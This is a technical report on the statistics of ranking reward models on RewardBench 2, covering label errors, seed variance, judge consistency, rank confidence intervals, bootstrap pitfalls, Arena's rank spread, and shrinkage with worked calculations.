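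But many readers take the average as a measure of general quality, and for them the choice of domains matters a lot. The leader's margin over the second model would be 4.2 points without Ties and 0.1 without Precise IF. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the sampling of items explains only about a quarter of the variance between the six margins, so most of it probably reflects real differences in what the two models are good at (own calculations). Items are therefore the right unit for a claim about these six skills, but a claim that one model is the better reward model in general has to account for the variation between domains. The published scores give little support for ranking the leader above the second model in general.

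### Wrong labels

Benchmarks also contain items whose label is wrong. Suppose each item is a pair of answers, and a fraction e of the labels are the wrong way round, regardless of which models would judge the pair correctly. A model with true accuracy p then gets credit when both it and the label are right, or when both are wrong:

measured accuracy = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

If a fraction e of the labels is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy a has an expected measured accuracy of (1 − 2e)a + e. The added e cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's, so the true gap between them is multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 10% of labels wrong, true accuracies of 80% and 78% become 74.0% and 72.4%, and the gap falls from 2 points to 1.6.

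Such errors leave the true order unchanged but make it harder to detect. When items have two answers, a wrong label turns an item that only model A got right into one that only model B got right. The models still disagree on just as many items, so the gap between their scores shrinks while its standard error hardly changes. At an error rate of 10%, the gap shrinks to 0.8 of its true size, and detecting it takes about 1.56 times as many items (1/0.8²). The gap shrinks less on RewardBench 2, where most items have four answers. If a model's wrong choices are spread evenly over the other three, an error rate of e multiplies the gap by 1 − 4e/3, so at 10% a 2-point gap becomes 1.7 points (own calculations).

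Estimates of e vary widely. Agreement between people gives one indication, since two annotators who make independent mistakes at rate e agree on a fraction 1 − 2e(1 − e) of pairs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) cites earlier work in which human evaluators of generated text were inconsistent on about 20% of pairs. If independent mistakes caused all of this inconsistency, each evaluator would be wrong about 11% of the time (own calculation). Some of it surely comes from differences in taste, where neither label is wrong.

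*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited the test part of HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of human preferences. A statistical method flagged 450 of the 8,552 pairs as suspicious, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed errors in 191 of them. In a comparison, Gemini found errors in 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs and 31.5% of flagged pairs. An error rate of 18.4% would shrink a 2-point gap between two reward models to 1.3 points. But the result depends heavily on which AI model does the audit. Any two of the three models used agreed on only 60% to 68% of pairs, and all three confirmed only 38 errors.

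The audit most relevant to the running example is *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026). Land and Bikel collected the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks, including both versions of RewardBench. Their method estimates each model's overall ability and flags items that stronger models "fail" more often than weaker ones, which suggests that the label is at fault. It flagged 874 of 19,164 items. A panel of strong language models judged the label wrong or debatable for 81% of the flagged items and 3% of the rest. These figures imply wrong or debatable labels on 6% to 7% of all items (own calculation). The share on RewardBench 2 alone could be higher or lower.

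Many of the errors came from the rules used to build the benchmarks. An answer might be marked correct because it met a formal constraint, even though a rejected answer served the user better. Other errors came from older datasets whose labels nobody had rechecked, and some items had no single best answer.

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports a smaller check with a contrasting result. Doctoral students in language processing judged the 50 items from the first RewardBench that the study's ten best reward models most often got wrong, and their majority vote agreed with the label 98% of the time. One possible explanation is that reward models trained in similar ways make the same mistakes, so an item they all miss may be hard rather than mislabeled, whereas Land and Bikel's panel was far more varied.

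Malik and colleagues checked some domains of RewardBench 2 more thoroughly than others. They verified every Math, Safety and Precise IF item by hand. For Factuality, they kept an item only if GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on the correct answer, which removed about 30% of the candidates, and then spot-checked the rest. For Focus, they verified the method of generating wrong answers, not each item. Factuality and Focus together contain just over half of the items and carry a third of the weight in the final score.

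The 1 − 2e rule assumes that wrong labels hurt all models equally, but Land and Bikel found an exception in Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in the running example. It agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they detected on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for other reward models. Its training data, which included 40 million pairs from public datasets, may have contained the same wrong labels, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks, but Land and Bikel could not tell which.

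Either way, if 5% of the items had such labels, the extra 40 points of agreement on those items would add 2.0 points to the model's score, as much as its lead over second place (own calculation). Nobody has measured the effect on that lead, but it is a stronger reason to doubt the model's first place than the sampling error, because adding more items of the same kind would not remove it.

Errors in training labels lower a reward model's measured accuracy much less than errors in test labels do. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped 10% of the labels in a reward model's training data, and the model's accuracy fell by 0.9 points. Swapping 10% of the test labels would lower the measured accuracy of a model that scores 80% by 6 points.

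### Training the same reward model again

The random seed of a training run determines the starting values of any new parameters and the order of the training data, so two runs that differ only in their seed produce different models. This matters to someone testing whether one dataset or method produces better reward models than another, but not to someone downloading a released model, whose weights are already fixed.

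There is very little evidence on how much a reward model's benchmark accuracy varies between random seeds. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, but their main comparison shows only the best run for each combination of base model and data. A separate list of 17 models in their paper includes two pairs with identical listed settings. One pair scored 60.0 and 59.1 on RewardBench 2, and the other scored 72.9 and 71.9. Each pair probably differs only in seed, although Malik and colleagues do not say so.

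Taken at face value, the two pairs imply a standard deviation of about 0.7 points between runs, but with so little data the 95% interval is about 0.35 to 4.2 (own calculations). The observed differences might also be due to chance. If the results of two runs have a correlation of 0.8 across items, the sampling error of the difference between them is about 0.7 points, which is large enough to produce a 1-point difference. The paper also gives a second set of scores for the same 17 models, and some differ from the first by up to 0.6 points.

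A much-cited kind of evidence for instability comes from reward models that share almost all their parameters. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) compared the scores of ten "independently trained" reward models. They trained one model based on Google's Gemma-2B, attached nine more output layers, froze the shared part and continued to train only the ten output layers, each with 2,048 parameters. The variance among the ten scores for the same answer was typically 3 to 4, and much higher on some prompts, but it measures differences between output layers on one shared model rather than between separately trained models.

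This variance is in raw rewards, not accuracy. Training uses only the differences between scores, so constant shifts alone can make raw rewards vary widely from one model to the next, as *RewardUQ* (2026) points out. Banerjee and colleagues showed that constant shifts were not the whole explanation, because the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' scores also varied. But accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so a model that puts the chosen answer 1 point ahead and one that puts it 5 points ahead are both right. Even models that make different choices can have the same accuracy, if each is right on half of the disputed items. The study therefore does not estimate how far a leaderboard score would move. It may also understate how much complete retraining would change the rewards, because its ten models share a frozen base.

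Experiments with ordinary language models suggest that seed effects can be large. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe they had tested. Part of the drop in the second run came from formatting, as 41% of its answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 10% and 3% in the other runs. A reward model that outputs a single number cannot fail in this way, so its accuracy may well be more stable.

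Kirouane and Petrocheilos also give a formula for the number of runs needed per recipe to detect a gap Δ at the 5% level nine times out of ten, when the standard deviation between runs is σ:

n ≥ 2 × ( (1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ )²

With the standard deviation of 4.4 points in their experiment, detecting a gap of 6.3 points requires about 11 runs of each recipe. If the standard deviation for reward models is 0.7 points, as the two pairs suggest, detecting a 2-point gap would take three runs of each recipe, a 1-point gap about 10, and a half-point gap about 38 (own calculations). Three runs of each recipe would be feasible for most published comparisons of reward model recipes, but few could be repeated 38 times.

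### Rerunning and rewording judges

Six of the 21 models in the running example are language models acting as judges. Their output usually involves some randomness, so the same judge may reach different verdicts on the same item. Yagubyan asked two small OpenAI models to compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority verdict. These changes were concentrated in a minority of pairs. About 30% of pairs had none, while another 28% had them in more than a fifth of the repeats. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were nearly equal in quality, so judges should be steadier on a benchmark whose wrong answers contain clear errors.

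Other measurements of judges' consistency vary widely. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent of three judges gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases on MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks. Two small models in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) gave identical ratings 97.3% and 92.3% of the time. The more consistent of the two agreed less with human ratings, so consistency alone does not show that a judge is accurate.

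Unlike the other sources in this section, rerun noise is already part of the ordinary standard error, as long as it is independent from item to item. Let q be the probability that a judge gets a given item right on any one run. The variance of a single result on a randomly chosen item splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = average of q(1 − q) + variance of q across items

The variance in a judge's results across items combines rerun noise with real variation in difficulty. Suppose a judge always gets 70% of items right, always gets 10% wrong and has an even chance of being right on each of the other 20%. Its expected score is 80%, and the total variance of 0.16 consists of 0.05 from reruns and 0.11 from the items. On 475 items, the standard error is 1.8 points for a single run and 1.5 for the average of very many runs (own calculation). The single-run figure already includes rerun noise, so adding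 a separate allowance for it would count it twice.

An error bar based only on reruns leaves out the larger part of the variation, which comes from the choice of items. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, a judge graded the same 200 items per task ten times. The resulting 95% intervals were 0.009 to 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, about as wide as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other. The real uncertainty in those gaps is greater, because the intervals don't include the variation that different items would add.

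The wording of a judge's instructions can cause errors that rerunning the same prompt won't reveal, because it may push many verdicts in the same direction. When Yagubyan rewrote the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of cases, though the test covered only ten questions. Neuhof and Benjamini found clear ranks on MMLU when they averaged over 100 wordings, which makes the error from wording ten times smaller than with a single one. Each judge's score on RewardBench 2 comes from one way of prompting, so their result does not show that judges can be ranked as clearly. Malik and colleagues also note that providers' safety filters may have blocked some requests in the Safety domain, which could lower a judge's score for reasons unrelated to its judgement.

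### Released models and training recipes

The table separates two uses of a ranking, comparing checkpoints and comparing recipes. A checkpoint is one saved set of weights that people can download or call. A recipe, which other developers might copy, is the combination of base model, data and settings that produced the checkpoint.

| Source of variation | When ranking released checkpoints | When ranking training recipes | How to measure it |
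|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | Matters | Matters | Paired standard error across items |
| Choice of domains | Matters for claims about general quality, but not for claims about these domains | Matters for the same claims | Spread of the gap across domains |
| Wrong labels | Shrink gaps, and favour a model that agrees with the errors | Can also favour a recipe whose training data contains the same errors | Fresh labels for a random sample of items |
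| Training seed | Does not matter, because the weights are fixed | Matters, and is almost unmeasured for reward models | Several complete training runs, each scored on the benchmark |
| Judge reruns | Matter for judges only, and are already in the single-run standard error | Matter if the recipe produces a judge | Repeated verdicts on each item |
| Wording of instructions | Matters for judges, especially if users write their own instructions | Matters if the recipe produces a judge | Several wordings, with the wording as the unit |

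## Confidence intervals for ranks

A leaderboard gives each model a single rank, but errors in the scores usually leave several ranks possible. A confidence interval for a rank is a range built to contain the model's true rank with a stated probability, usually 95%. Calculating one requires only the differences between the models' scores and the standard errors of those differences, so the published RewardBench 2 table is enough for a worked example.

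### True ranks when models tie

A model's true rank is its place when all the models are ordered by true score, with 1 as the best. If two models have the same true score, neither has a single true place. Al Mohamad and colleagues, who rank institutions, therefore give each one a rank set. For a model, the set runs from 1 plus the number of models with higher true scores to the total number of models minus the number with lower true scores. Four models with true scores of 84, 80, 80 and 78 have the rank sets {1}, {2, 3}, {2, 3} and {4}. The tied models get both places because the smallest change in either score could put either one ahead. An interval for a tied model counts as correct only if it contains the whole set.

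Two different reward models rarely have exactly the same true score, but near-ties are common and are indistinguishable from exact ties on a benchmark of limited size. A method that fails at ties will therefore also fail on most leaderboards.

### From pairwise tests to an interval

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, describe a procedure for a single benchmark that rests on a theorem by the statistician Sture Holm. For a model A among M models, it has five steps:

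1. Compute the z-score of the gap between A and each of the other M − 1 models, using the paired standard error if item-level results are available.
2. Turn each z-score into two p-values, one for each direction. The first is the chance that the other model would lead A by at least this much if it were not truly better. The second swaps the two models.
3. Put the M − 1 p-values for "better than A" through Holm's procedure with a permitted error rate of 2.5%. Let a be the number of models that pass.
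4. Do the same with the p-values for "worse than A", and let b be the number that pass.
5. The interval runs from 1 + a to M − b.

Holm's procedure corrects for the number of tests. If all 21 models in the running example were equally good, testing one of them against the other 20 at the usual 5% level would produce one false difference on average. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, requires every p-value to be at most α/K, where α is the permitted error rate and K is the number of tests. Holm's is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and requires the first to be at most α/K, the second at most α/(K − 1), and so on, up to α for the last. When a p-value exceeds its limit, the procedure stops and treats that difference and all the remaining ones as not significant. With 20 tests and an α of 2.5%, the z-scores must exceed 3.02, 3.01, 2.99 and so on, down to 1.96.

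The relaxed limits still keep the chance of accepting any false difference to at most α. Suppose m of the K differences are not real. Only the K − m real differences can be accepted before the first false one, so the limit for that false one is at most α/m. The chance that a given false difference has a p-value that small is at most α/m, so the chance that any of the m does is at most α. This holds however strongly the tests are correlated, which matters here because all 20 comparisons involve the same model.

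If a models really are better than A and b models really are worse, A's true rank must lie in the interval from 1 + a to M − b. The interval can miss the true rank only if at least one accepted difference is false. Each of the two runs of Holm's procedure has at most a 2.5% chance of accepting a false difference, so the interval has at most a 5% chance of missing the true rank.

### The running example

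The eleventh model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2, serves as an example of the steps. The table lists the six models furthest above it, with gaps recomputed from the domain scores and each model's standard error (own calculations). The correlation is between two models' results on the items in each domain.

| Model above | Lead over the eleventh (points) | z, unrelated errors | z, correlation 0.5 | z needed |
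|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 8.08 | 5.20 | 7.3 | 3.02 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 6.03 | 3.94 | 5.5 | 3.01 |
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | 4.50 | 2.93 | 4.1 | 2.99 |
| PGRM | 3.95 | 2.55 | 3.6 | 2.97 |
| gemini-2.5-pro | 3.43 | 2.19 | 3.06 | 2.96 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 2.32 | 1.43 | 2.0 | 2.94 |

If the errors are uncorrelated, two models are significantly better than this one and the third just misses the threshold, so the best possible rank is 3. Even the last model in the table is not significantly worse, with a z of 2.18 against the required 3.02, so the interval runs from 3 to 21. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, five models are significantly better and one is significantly worse, so the interval runs from 6 to 20.

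The next table shows the procedure's results for all 21 models (own calculations). A few of the limits depend on narrow margins and could move by one place if the published scores had more decimals.

| Place | Model | Interval, unrelated errors | Interval, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| 2 | LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 1–6 | 1–5 |
| 3 | LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | 1–10 | 2–7 |
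| 4 | PGRM | 1–14 | 2–7 |
| 5 | gemini-2.5-pro | 1–16 | 2–10 |
| 6 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 2–18 | 3–15 |
| 7 | gemini-2.5-flash | 2–20 | 3–16 |
| 8 | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 3–21 | 5–18 |
| 9 | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 3–21 | 5–19 |
| 10 | claude-opus-4-20250514 | 3–21 | 5–19 |
| 11 | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 3–21 | 6–20 |
| 12 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 4–21 | 6–21 |
| 13 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 4–21 | 6–21 |
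| 14 | claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219 | 4–21 | 6–21 |
| 15 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 5–21 | 6–21 |
| 16 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 5–21 | 7–21 |
| 17 | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 6–21 | 8–21 |
| 18 | Llama-SARM-4B | 6–21 | 8–21 |
| 19 | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 7–21 | 9–21 |
| 20 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 7–21 | 11–21 |
| 21 | LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.1 | 8–21 | 13–21 |

Ranks at the top of the table are much more precise than the rest because the gaps between models are larger there. The average interval contains 15 of the 21 places if the errors are unrelated and 12 if their correlation is 0.5. If the errors are unrelated, the model in eighth place could be last, and the one in last place could be eighth.

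These are places among the 21 listed models only. Malik and colleagues evaluated more than 100, and some just outside the table may truly be better than some inside it. An interval that ends at 21 could therefore extend further in a ranking of all the models. Ranking 100 models would also raise the first z-score needed from 3.02 to 3.48. The intervals cover only sampling error and don't account for the leader's tendency to agree with wrong labels.

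### One model or all of them

The 95% guarantee above is marginal, meaning it holds for one model chosen before anyone looks at the results. That is enough for a developer who wants to know where its own model ranks. It does not hold for a reader who looks up whichever model came first, because that choice depends on the results. Marginal intervals also do not guarantee 95% simultaneous coverage, which would mean a 95% chance that all 21 intervals are right at once.

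Al Mohamad and colleagues use a test that John Tukey devised in 1953 to get simultaneous coverage for the ranks of institutions. Applied to reward models, the test uses the same z-score threshold for every pair. The threshold is the value that the largest z-score among all pairs of M equally good models would exceed only 5% of the time. For 21 models it is about 3.57. The probability of finding any false difference in the table is then at most 5%, so all the intervals are correct at once at least 95% of the time.

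In the running example, Tukey's test gives the leader a rank interval of about 1 to 5 if the errors are unrelated and 1 to 3 if their correlation is 0.5. The corresponding intervals for the eleventh model are 3 to 21 and 5 to 21 (own calculations). The leader's marginal interval of 1 to 2 is therefore too narrow for anyone who picked the model because it came first. A leaderboard that shows intervals for every model should use simultaneous ones, since readers will compare whichever models interest them.

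Tukey's test is exact when all the models are equally good, but it is cautious otherwise. In simulations by Al Mohamad and colleagues, intervals with a 90% target covered all the true ranks more than 99% of the time. If exact ties are ruled out, the test can be less strict without losing the guarantee. With 30 institutions estimated with equal precision, testing at the 30% level still gives 95% coverage. The less strict test is reasonable for reward models, which are unlikely to tie exactly.

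### Methods that use the correlation between models

Al Mohamad and colleagues assume independent errors, but the errors of reward models tested on the same items are not independent. Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm (2024) developed a more general method for ranking neighbourhoods by how much children's incomes depend on their parents' incomes, and for ranking countries by school results. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) describe the method and provide software for it in *csranks*.

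Their method starts from the covariance matrix, which lists the variance of each model's score and how the errors of each pair vary together. The software draws many sets of random errors with this pattern and records the largest z-score in each set. The required z-score is the value that only 5% of these largest z-scores exceed. The software compares all pairs of models for simultaneous intervals, but only pairs that include the model in question for a marginal interval. It then counts the models shown to be better and worse, as before.

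A benchmark operator with item-level results can estimate the whole matrix directly. Most of the benefit comes from the smaller standard errors of paired differences, which Holm's procedure can also use. The simulated limit adds a little more. With 21 models and equal, independent errors, it lowers the z-score for a marginal interval from 3.02 to about 2.9 (own calculation). Holm's procedure is simpler and makes no assumption about how the tests are correlated, so it is a sensible default. Neuhof and Benjamini also caution that the csranks software assumes normally distributed errors and does not suit small samples.

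Pairwise tests can miss a difference between two groups of models when no single pair is far enough apart. *Simultaneous confidence sets for ranks using the partitioning principle* (Al Mohamad, van Zwet and colleagues, 2018) tests whole orderings instead of pairs. In simulations, this worked better than Tukey's test when the true values were close together or the data noisy, as in the middle of most leaderboards. The number of orderings grows faster than exponentially with the number of items ranked, but shortcuts make the method feasible for about 50 institutions.

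Rank sets can also be built when most labels come from a language model instead of people. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri et al., 2024) combines a small set of human preferences with a large set of judgements by a strong model. It uses the human preferences to measure the model's error, corrects the scores, and builds rank sets that jointly cover the ranking people would give. Rank sets based on the model's judgements alone were often inconsistent with human preferences. The same method could help with Factuality on RewardBench 2, where two language models supplied the labels, but nobody appears to have applied it to a reward model benchmark.

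### Why the plain bootstrap fails when models tie

An analyst can bootstrap a confidence interval for each model's rank by resampling the items, ranking the models on each resample, and reporting the middle 95% of each model's ranks. Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, proved that this generally gives the wrong distribution of ranks when models tie.

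Bootstrap intervals for ranks can mislead because every resample is drawn as if the observed gaps between models were the true ones. Suppose five models have the same true score, but one happens to score a standard error above the other four. Because the models are tied, that model's rank over many benchmarks would average 3, with a variance of 2. Hall and Miller calculated that its rank in the resamples averages 1.95, with a variance of 1.4. Because the resamples preserve the model's chance lead, the interval is both off-centre and too narrow.

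More data does not solve the problem. As a benchmark grows, gaps due to chance shrink at the same rate as their standard errors, so a model that scored well by chance still looks better by the same number of standard errors. Near-ties cause the same problem when the true gap is about as small as its standard error. In the running example, most observed gaps between neighbours are well below their standard errors, which exceed 1 point even at a correlation of 0.5.

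Neuhof and Benjamini compared the bootstrap with their own test-based method in simulations of 10 and 30 models. The table shows the share of models whose interval contained the true rank, averaged over target levels of 90%, 95% and 98%.

| Method | Without ties | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Pairwise tests with Holm's procedure | 0.999 | 0.98 |

The bootstrap did worse with more models. With ties, 30 models and a 95% target, its intervals covered about 57% of the true ranks, whether each model had 10 results or 200. With 200 results per model, the valid intervals were only somewhat wider, spanning about 32% of the possible ranks on average, against 25% for the bootstrap.

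Joint coverage can be even worse. Al Mohamad and colleagues tested an earlier method that builds simultaneous intervals from the same kind of simulation. With ten nearly equal institutions, all ten intervals contained the true ranks only 37% of the time instead of 95%. They advise against using bootstrap methods for ranks. Marshall and Spiegelhalter's ranges for fertility clinics came from such a simulation, so the uncertainty about the clinics' ranks was probably even larger than they reported. Hall and Miller's remedy is to draw smaller resamples, which made their intervals for 75 Australian schools 58% longer on average.

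### Arena's rank spread

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula and publishes a "rank spread" beside each model's rank. Neuhof and Benjamini applied their method to a public dataset of about 140,000 Arena comparisons, using the 45 models with more than 2,000 comparisons each.

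Their intervals were the same as Arena's rank spread for 23 models, wider for 21 and narrower for one (own count). Under both methods, Gemini 2.5 Pro was alone in first place and OpenAI's o3 ranked between 2 and 7. Most changes were by one or two places. The largest was for Claude Sonnet 4, whose range widened from 27–32 to 25–35.

The close agreement is surprising, because Arena's spread seems to come from a cruder rule. For all seven models checked for this report, the published range matches the one obtained by counting the models whose 95% score intervals lie entirely above or below the model's own. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) warn in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* that ranks inferred from intervals for single scores are generally invalid. Such ranges can be too wide or too narrow, because a ranking depends on the differences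 between models' scores.

Two errors in the rule probably offset each other here. It doesn't correct for multiple tests, which makes the ranges too narrow. But requiring two intervals not to overlap is stricter than a single test. For independent estimates with equal standard errors, it requires a z-score of about 2.8 instead of 1.96. With 45 models, the z-score threshold in Holm's procedure starts at 3.25 and falls to 1.96, so the same differences often count as significant under both methods (own calculation). The offset would be less reliable on a reward model benchmark, because the models are scored on the same items and the non-overlap rule ignores the extra precision this gives.

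### Ranks on a new task

A rank confidence interval concerns a model's rank on the kind of items the benchmark contains, but users often want to know where the model would rank on a task the benchmark does not include. Neuhof and Benjamini address this with a rank prediction interval. They first compute an ordinary rank confidence interval for each of N tasks, then sort the N lower ends and the N upper ends and cut off a share of the most extreme values on each side.

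If the new task comes from the same population as the others, the lower end of its rank interval is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sorted order of lower ends, and the same is true of the upper end. The method uses the k-th smallest lower end and the k-th largest upper end as cut-offs, where k is (N + 1)β/2 rounded down, which keeps the chance of falling outside them to β. The final interval covers the model's true rank on the new task with probability at least 1 − β − α, where α is the error rate of the individual rank intervals.

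Neuhof and Benjamini applied this to TabArena, which compares 44 prediction models on 51 datasets. TabArena's overall score placed one version of a simple nearest-neighbour method above five other models. The prediction intervals put every version of that method at the bottom, because it consistently ranked among the worst on individual datasets. They also analysed MMLU, where 15 language models formed clear groups in high school macroeconomics but were indistinguishable in abstract algebra. Adding questions would narrow the interval for each subject but would not remove the differences between subjects, so a prediction interval can stay wide however large the benchmark grows.

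RewardBench 2 has too few domains for this method to be very informative. With six domains, k reaches 1 only if β is at least 2/7, or about 29%. Adding an α of 5% lowers the guarantee to only 66%, and the interval must still run from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end. If the errors are unrelated, the leader's interval on the Ties domain alone covers all 21 places, so its prediction interval for a new domain does too (own calculations).

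### Gaps too small to matter

With enough items, a difference of a tenth of a point becomes statistically significant, and a rank interval would count it as a full place. To prevent this, the analyst sets an indifference margin, δ, in advance. If the gap between two models is smaller than δ, it makes no practical difference which is better. The analyst then tests whether one model is more than δ better than another by subtracting δ from the observed gap and dividing the result by the gap's standard error. Models whose true scores lie within δ of each other count as tied.

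If the errors are unrelated, a margin of 1 point widens the leader's marginal interval from 1–2 to 1–5 and leaves the eleventh model's at 3–21. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the leader's interval stays at 1–2 and the eleventh model's widens from 6–20 to 4–21 (own calculations). The margin has little effect in the middle of the table because sampling error already hides differences of that size. It would matter much more on a benchmark with tens of thousands of items. Choosing the margin δ requires knowing how much a point of benchmark accuracy improves the answers people receive, which none of these methods can measure.

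Two models are practically equal, within a margin δ, if the whole confidence interval for their gap lies between −δ and δ. A failed test for a difference is not enough to show this. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B and Claude Opus 4, in places 9 and 10, have almost identical averages. But at a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for their gap runs from about −2.2 to 2.2 points (own calculation), so the benchmark cannot establish that they are within even 2 points of each other.

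### Are valid intervals too wide to use?

A rank interval of 3 to 21 is little help to a reader. Al Mohamad, van Zwet and colleagues acknowledge that published rank intervals for universities and medical institutions are often too wide to support much of a conclusion. The method may be at fault if the test is too weak to find real differences, but an interval can also be wide because there are hardly any differences to find.

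Al Mohamad and colleagues ranked 61 Dutch hospitals that operate on abdominal aneurysms, which are dangerous swellings of the body's main artery. When they ranked the hospitals by deaths within 30 days, nearly every confidence interval covered the whole list. When they ranked the same hospitals by the type of surgery used, only seven had intervals that included first place. A separate test found no sign that death rates differed between the hospitals (p = 0.95) but strong evidence that the type of surgery did (p < 0.001). The method could detect differences that were large enough, so the wide intervals for deaths mostly reflected how similar the hospitals' death rates were.

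Using item-level results is the easiest way to narrow the intervals for reward models, because it replaces the assumption that the models' errors are unrelated with their actual paired errors. Adding items also narrows the intervals, but slowly. Separating two models half a point apart at the first step of Holm's procedure would take roughly 82,000 items, about 44 times as many as RewardBench 2 has, even if the models' errors had a correlation of 0.5 (own calculation).

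Averaging over many kinds of prompt can also hide differences between models that are clear for some kinds. Avelar Menendez and colleagues let each model's score depend on prompt length, using about 55,000 Arena comparisons. For two of the five models in their example, Vicuna-7b and GPT-4-1106, the rank intervals were narrow for short prompts and wider for longer ones. Where the data could not order two models, their method did not rank one above the other.

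Comparing fewer models also takes less evidence. If someone is choosing among three reward models named in advance, each has only two rivals to be tested against, so the first z-score needed falls from 3.02 to 2.24. For the models in places 1, 3 and 5 of the running example, the leader's z-scores against the other two are 2.4 and 3.0, assuming unrelated errors. These are high enough to rank it first of the three (own calculation), but not to determine its place in the full table.

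## Shrinkage and the share of the spread that is real

Shrinkage uses the whole table at once, whereas rank intervals come from comparing models in pairs. If most models score near 77 and one scores 84, that model is probably good but probably also had some luck, so its true score is likely a little below 84. The same reasoning gives one number for how much of a table's spread reflects real differences.

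### The two-level model

Suppose the models' true scores have mean μ and variance τ². Each observed score is a true score plus a sampling error with variance s², the square of the standard error. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the observed scores have variance τ² + s².

A shrunken estimate moves an observed score x part of the way towards the average:

estimate = μ + w(x − μ)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and the best value balances two kinds of mistake. The estimate keeps a share w of the sampling error, which adds w²s² to its expected squared error. It also ignores a share 1 − w of the model's real distance from the average, which adds (1 − w)²τ². The total is smallest when ws² = (1 − w)τ², so

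w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Shrinkage hardly moves a precise score, which has a small s², but moves a noisy one most of the way to the average. If the true scores and the errors both follow bell curves, the remaining uncertainty about a true score has variance ws². Statisticians call this method empirical Bayes because the analyst estimates μ and τ² from the table itself.

In the running example, the 21 averages have a mean of 76.7 and a variance of 9.7. The sampling variance averages 1.3, which leaves 8.3 for τ² and gives a weight of 0.86. Shrinkage lowers the leader's score from 84.1 to 83.1 and raises the last model's from 72.5 to 73.1. It reduces the expected squared error of a typical score by 14% (own calculations).

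### Rankability

For a whole table, τ²/(τ² + s²) is the share of the observed variance that comes from true differences. This share is the table's rankability, and it is 0.86 in the running example. It is also the correlation to expect between the observed scores and a second set from fresh items of the same kind. (Van Houwelingen and colleagues call this ratio the "proportion true variation" and use "rankability" for a similar measure based on percentiles. The two measures nearly agreed in their data.)

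Rankability depends on precision as well as on the size of the real differences. Among 112 Dutch maternity centres, rankability was 0.91 for the rate of Caesarean sections in births at term, but only 0.19 for deaths among very premature babies. The real differences between centres were larger for deaths, with a τ² of 0.34 against 0.12 for Caesareans. But the average centre had 695 births at term and only 14 very premature babies, so its death rate was much less precise, and most of the observed spread in death rates was due to chance.

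The figure of 0.86 treats the models' errors as unrelated, which makes it too low for judging the order, since an error shared by all the models cannot change their order. If every pair of models has errors with correlation r, the expected variance between observed scores is

τ² + (1 − r)s²

Therefore, only (1 − r)s² should count as noise. With a correlation of 0.5, the noise falls from 1.3 to 0.7 and rankability rises to 0.93 (own calculations). Shrinkage cannot remove the shared error, because the average of 76.7 contains it too. At that correlation, the shrunken scores could easily all be too high, or all too low, by 0.8 points.

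Rankability falls to about 0.41, with a 95% interval from 0 to about 0.7 (own calculations), if the six domains are treated as a sample of all the skills a reward model might need. The noise then includes variation in each model's strengths from domain to domain. Most of the spread reflects real differences in these six skills, but perhaps less than half of it would carry over to six new ones.

Rankability also counts any stable advantage as real. If the top-ranked model gains points by agreeing with wrong labels, as Land and Bikel's audit suggests it may, those points count towards τ².

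### Why the middle is still unresolved

Rankability can be 0.86 even in a table where places 8 to 15 lie within 1.4 points of each other, because variance depends on squared distances from the average and the models furthest from the average contribute most. In the running example, the top three models account for half of the total squared distance, while the eight models in places 8 to 15 account for 3%. Rankability therefore gives very little information about those eight.

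Rankability describes a typical pair of models, and most pairs are not adjacent in the ranking. With a rankability of 0.86, the observed order of two models picked at random is right about 88% of the time. But when two models score half a point apart, the higher-scoring one is truly better only about 61% of the time, or 66% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5 (own calculations, assuming normal distributions).

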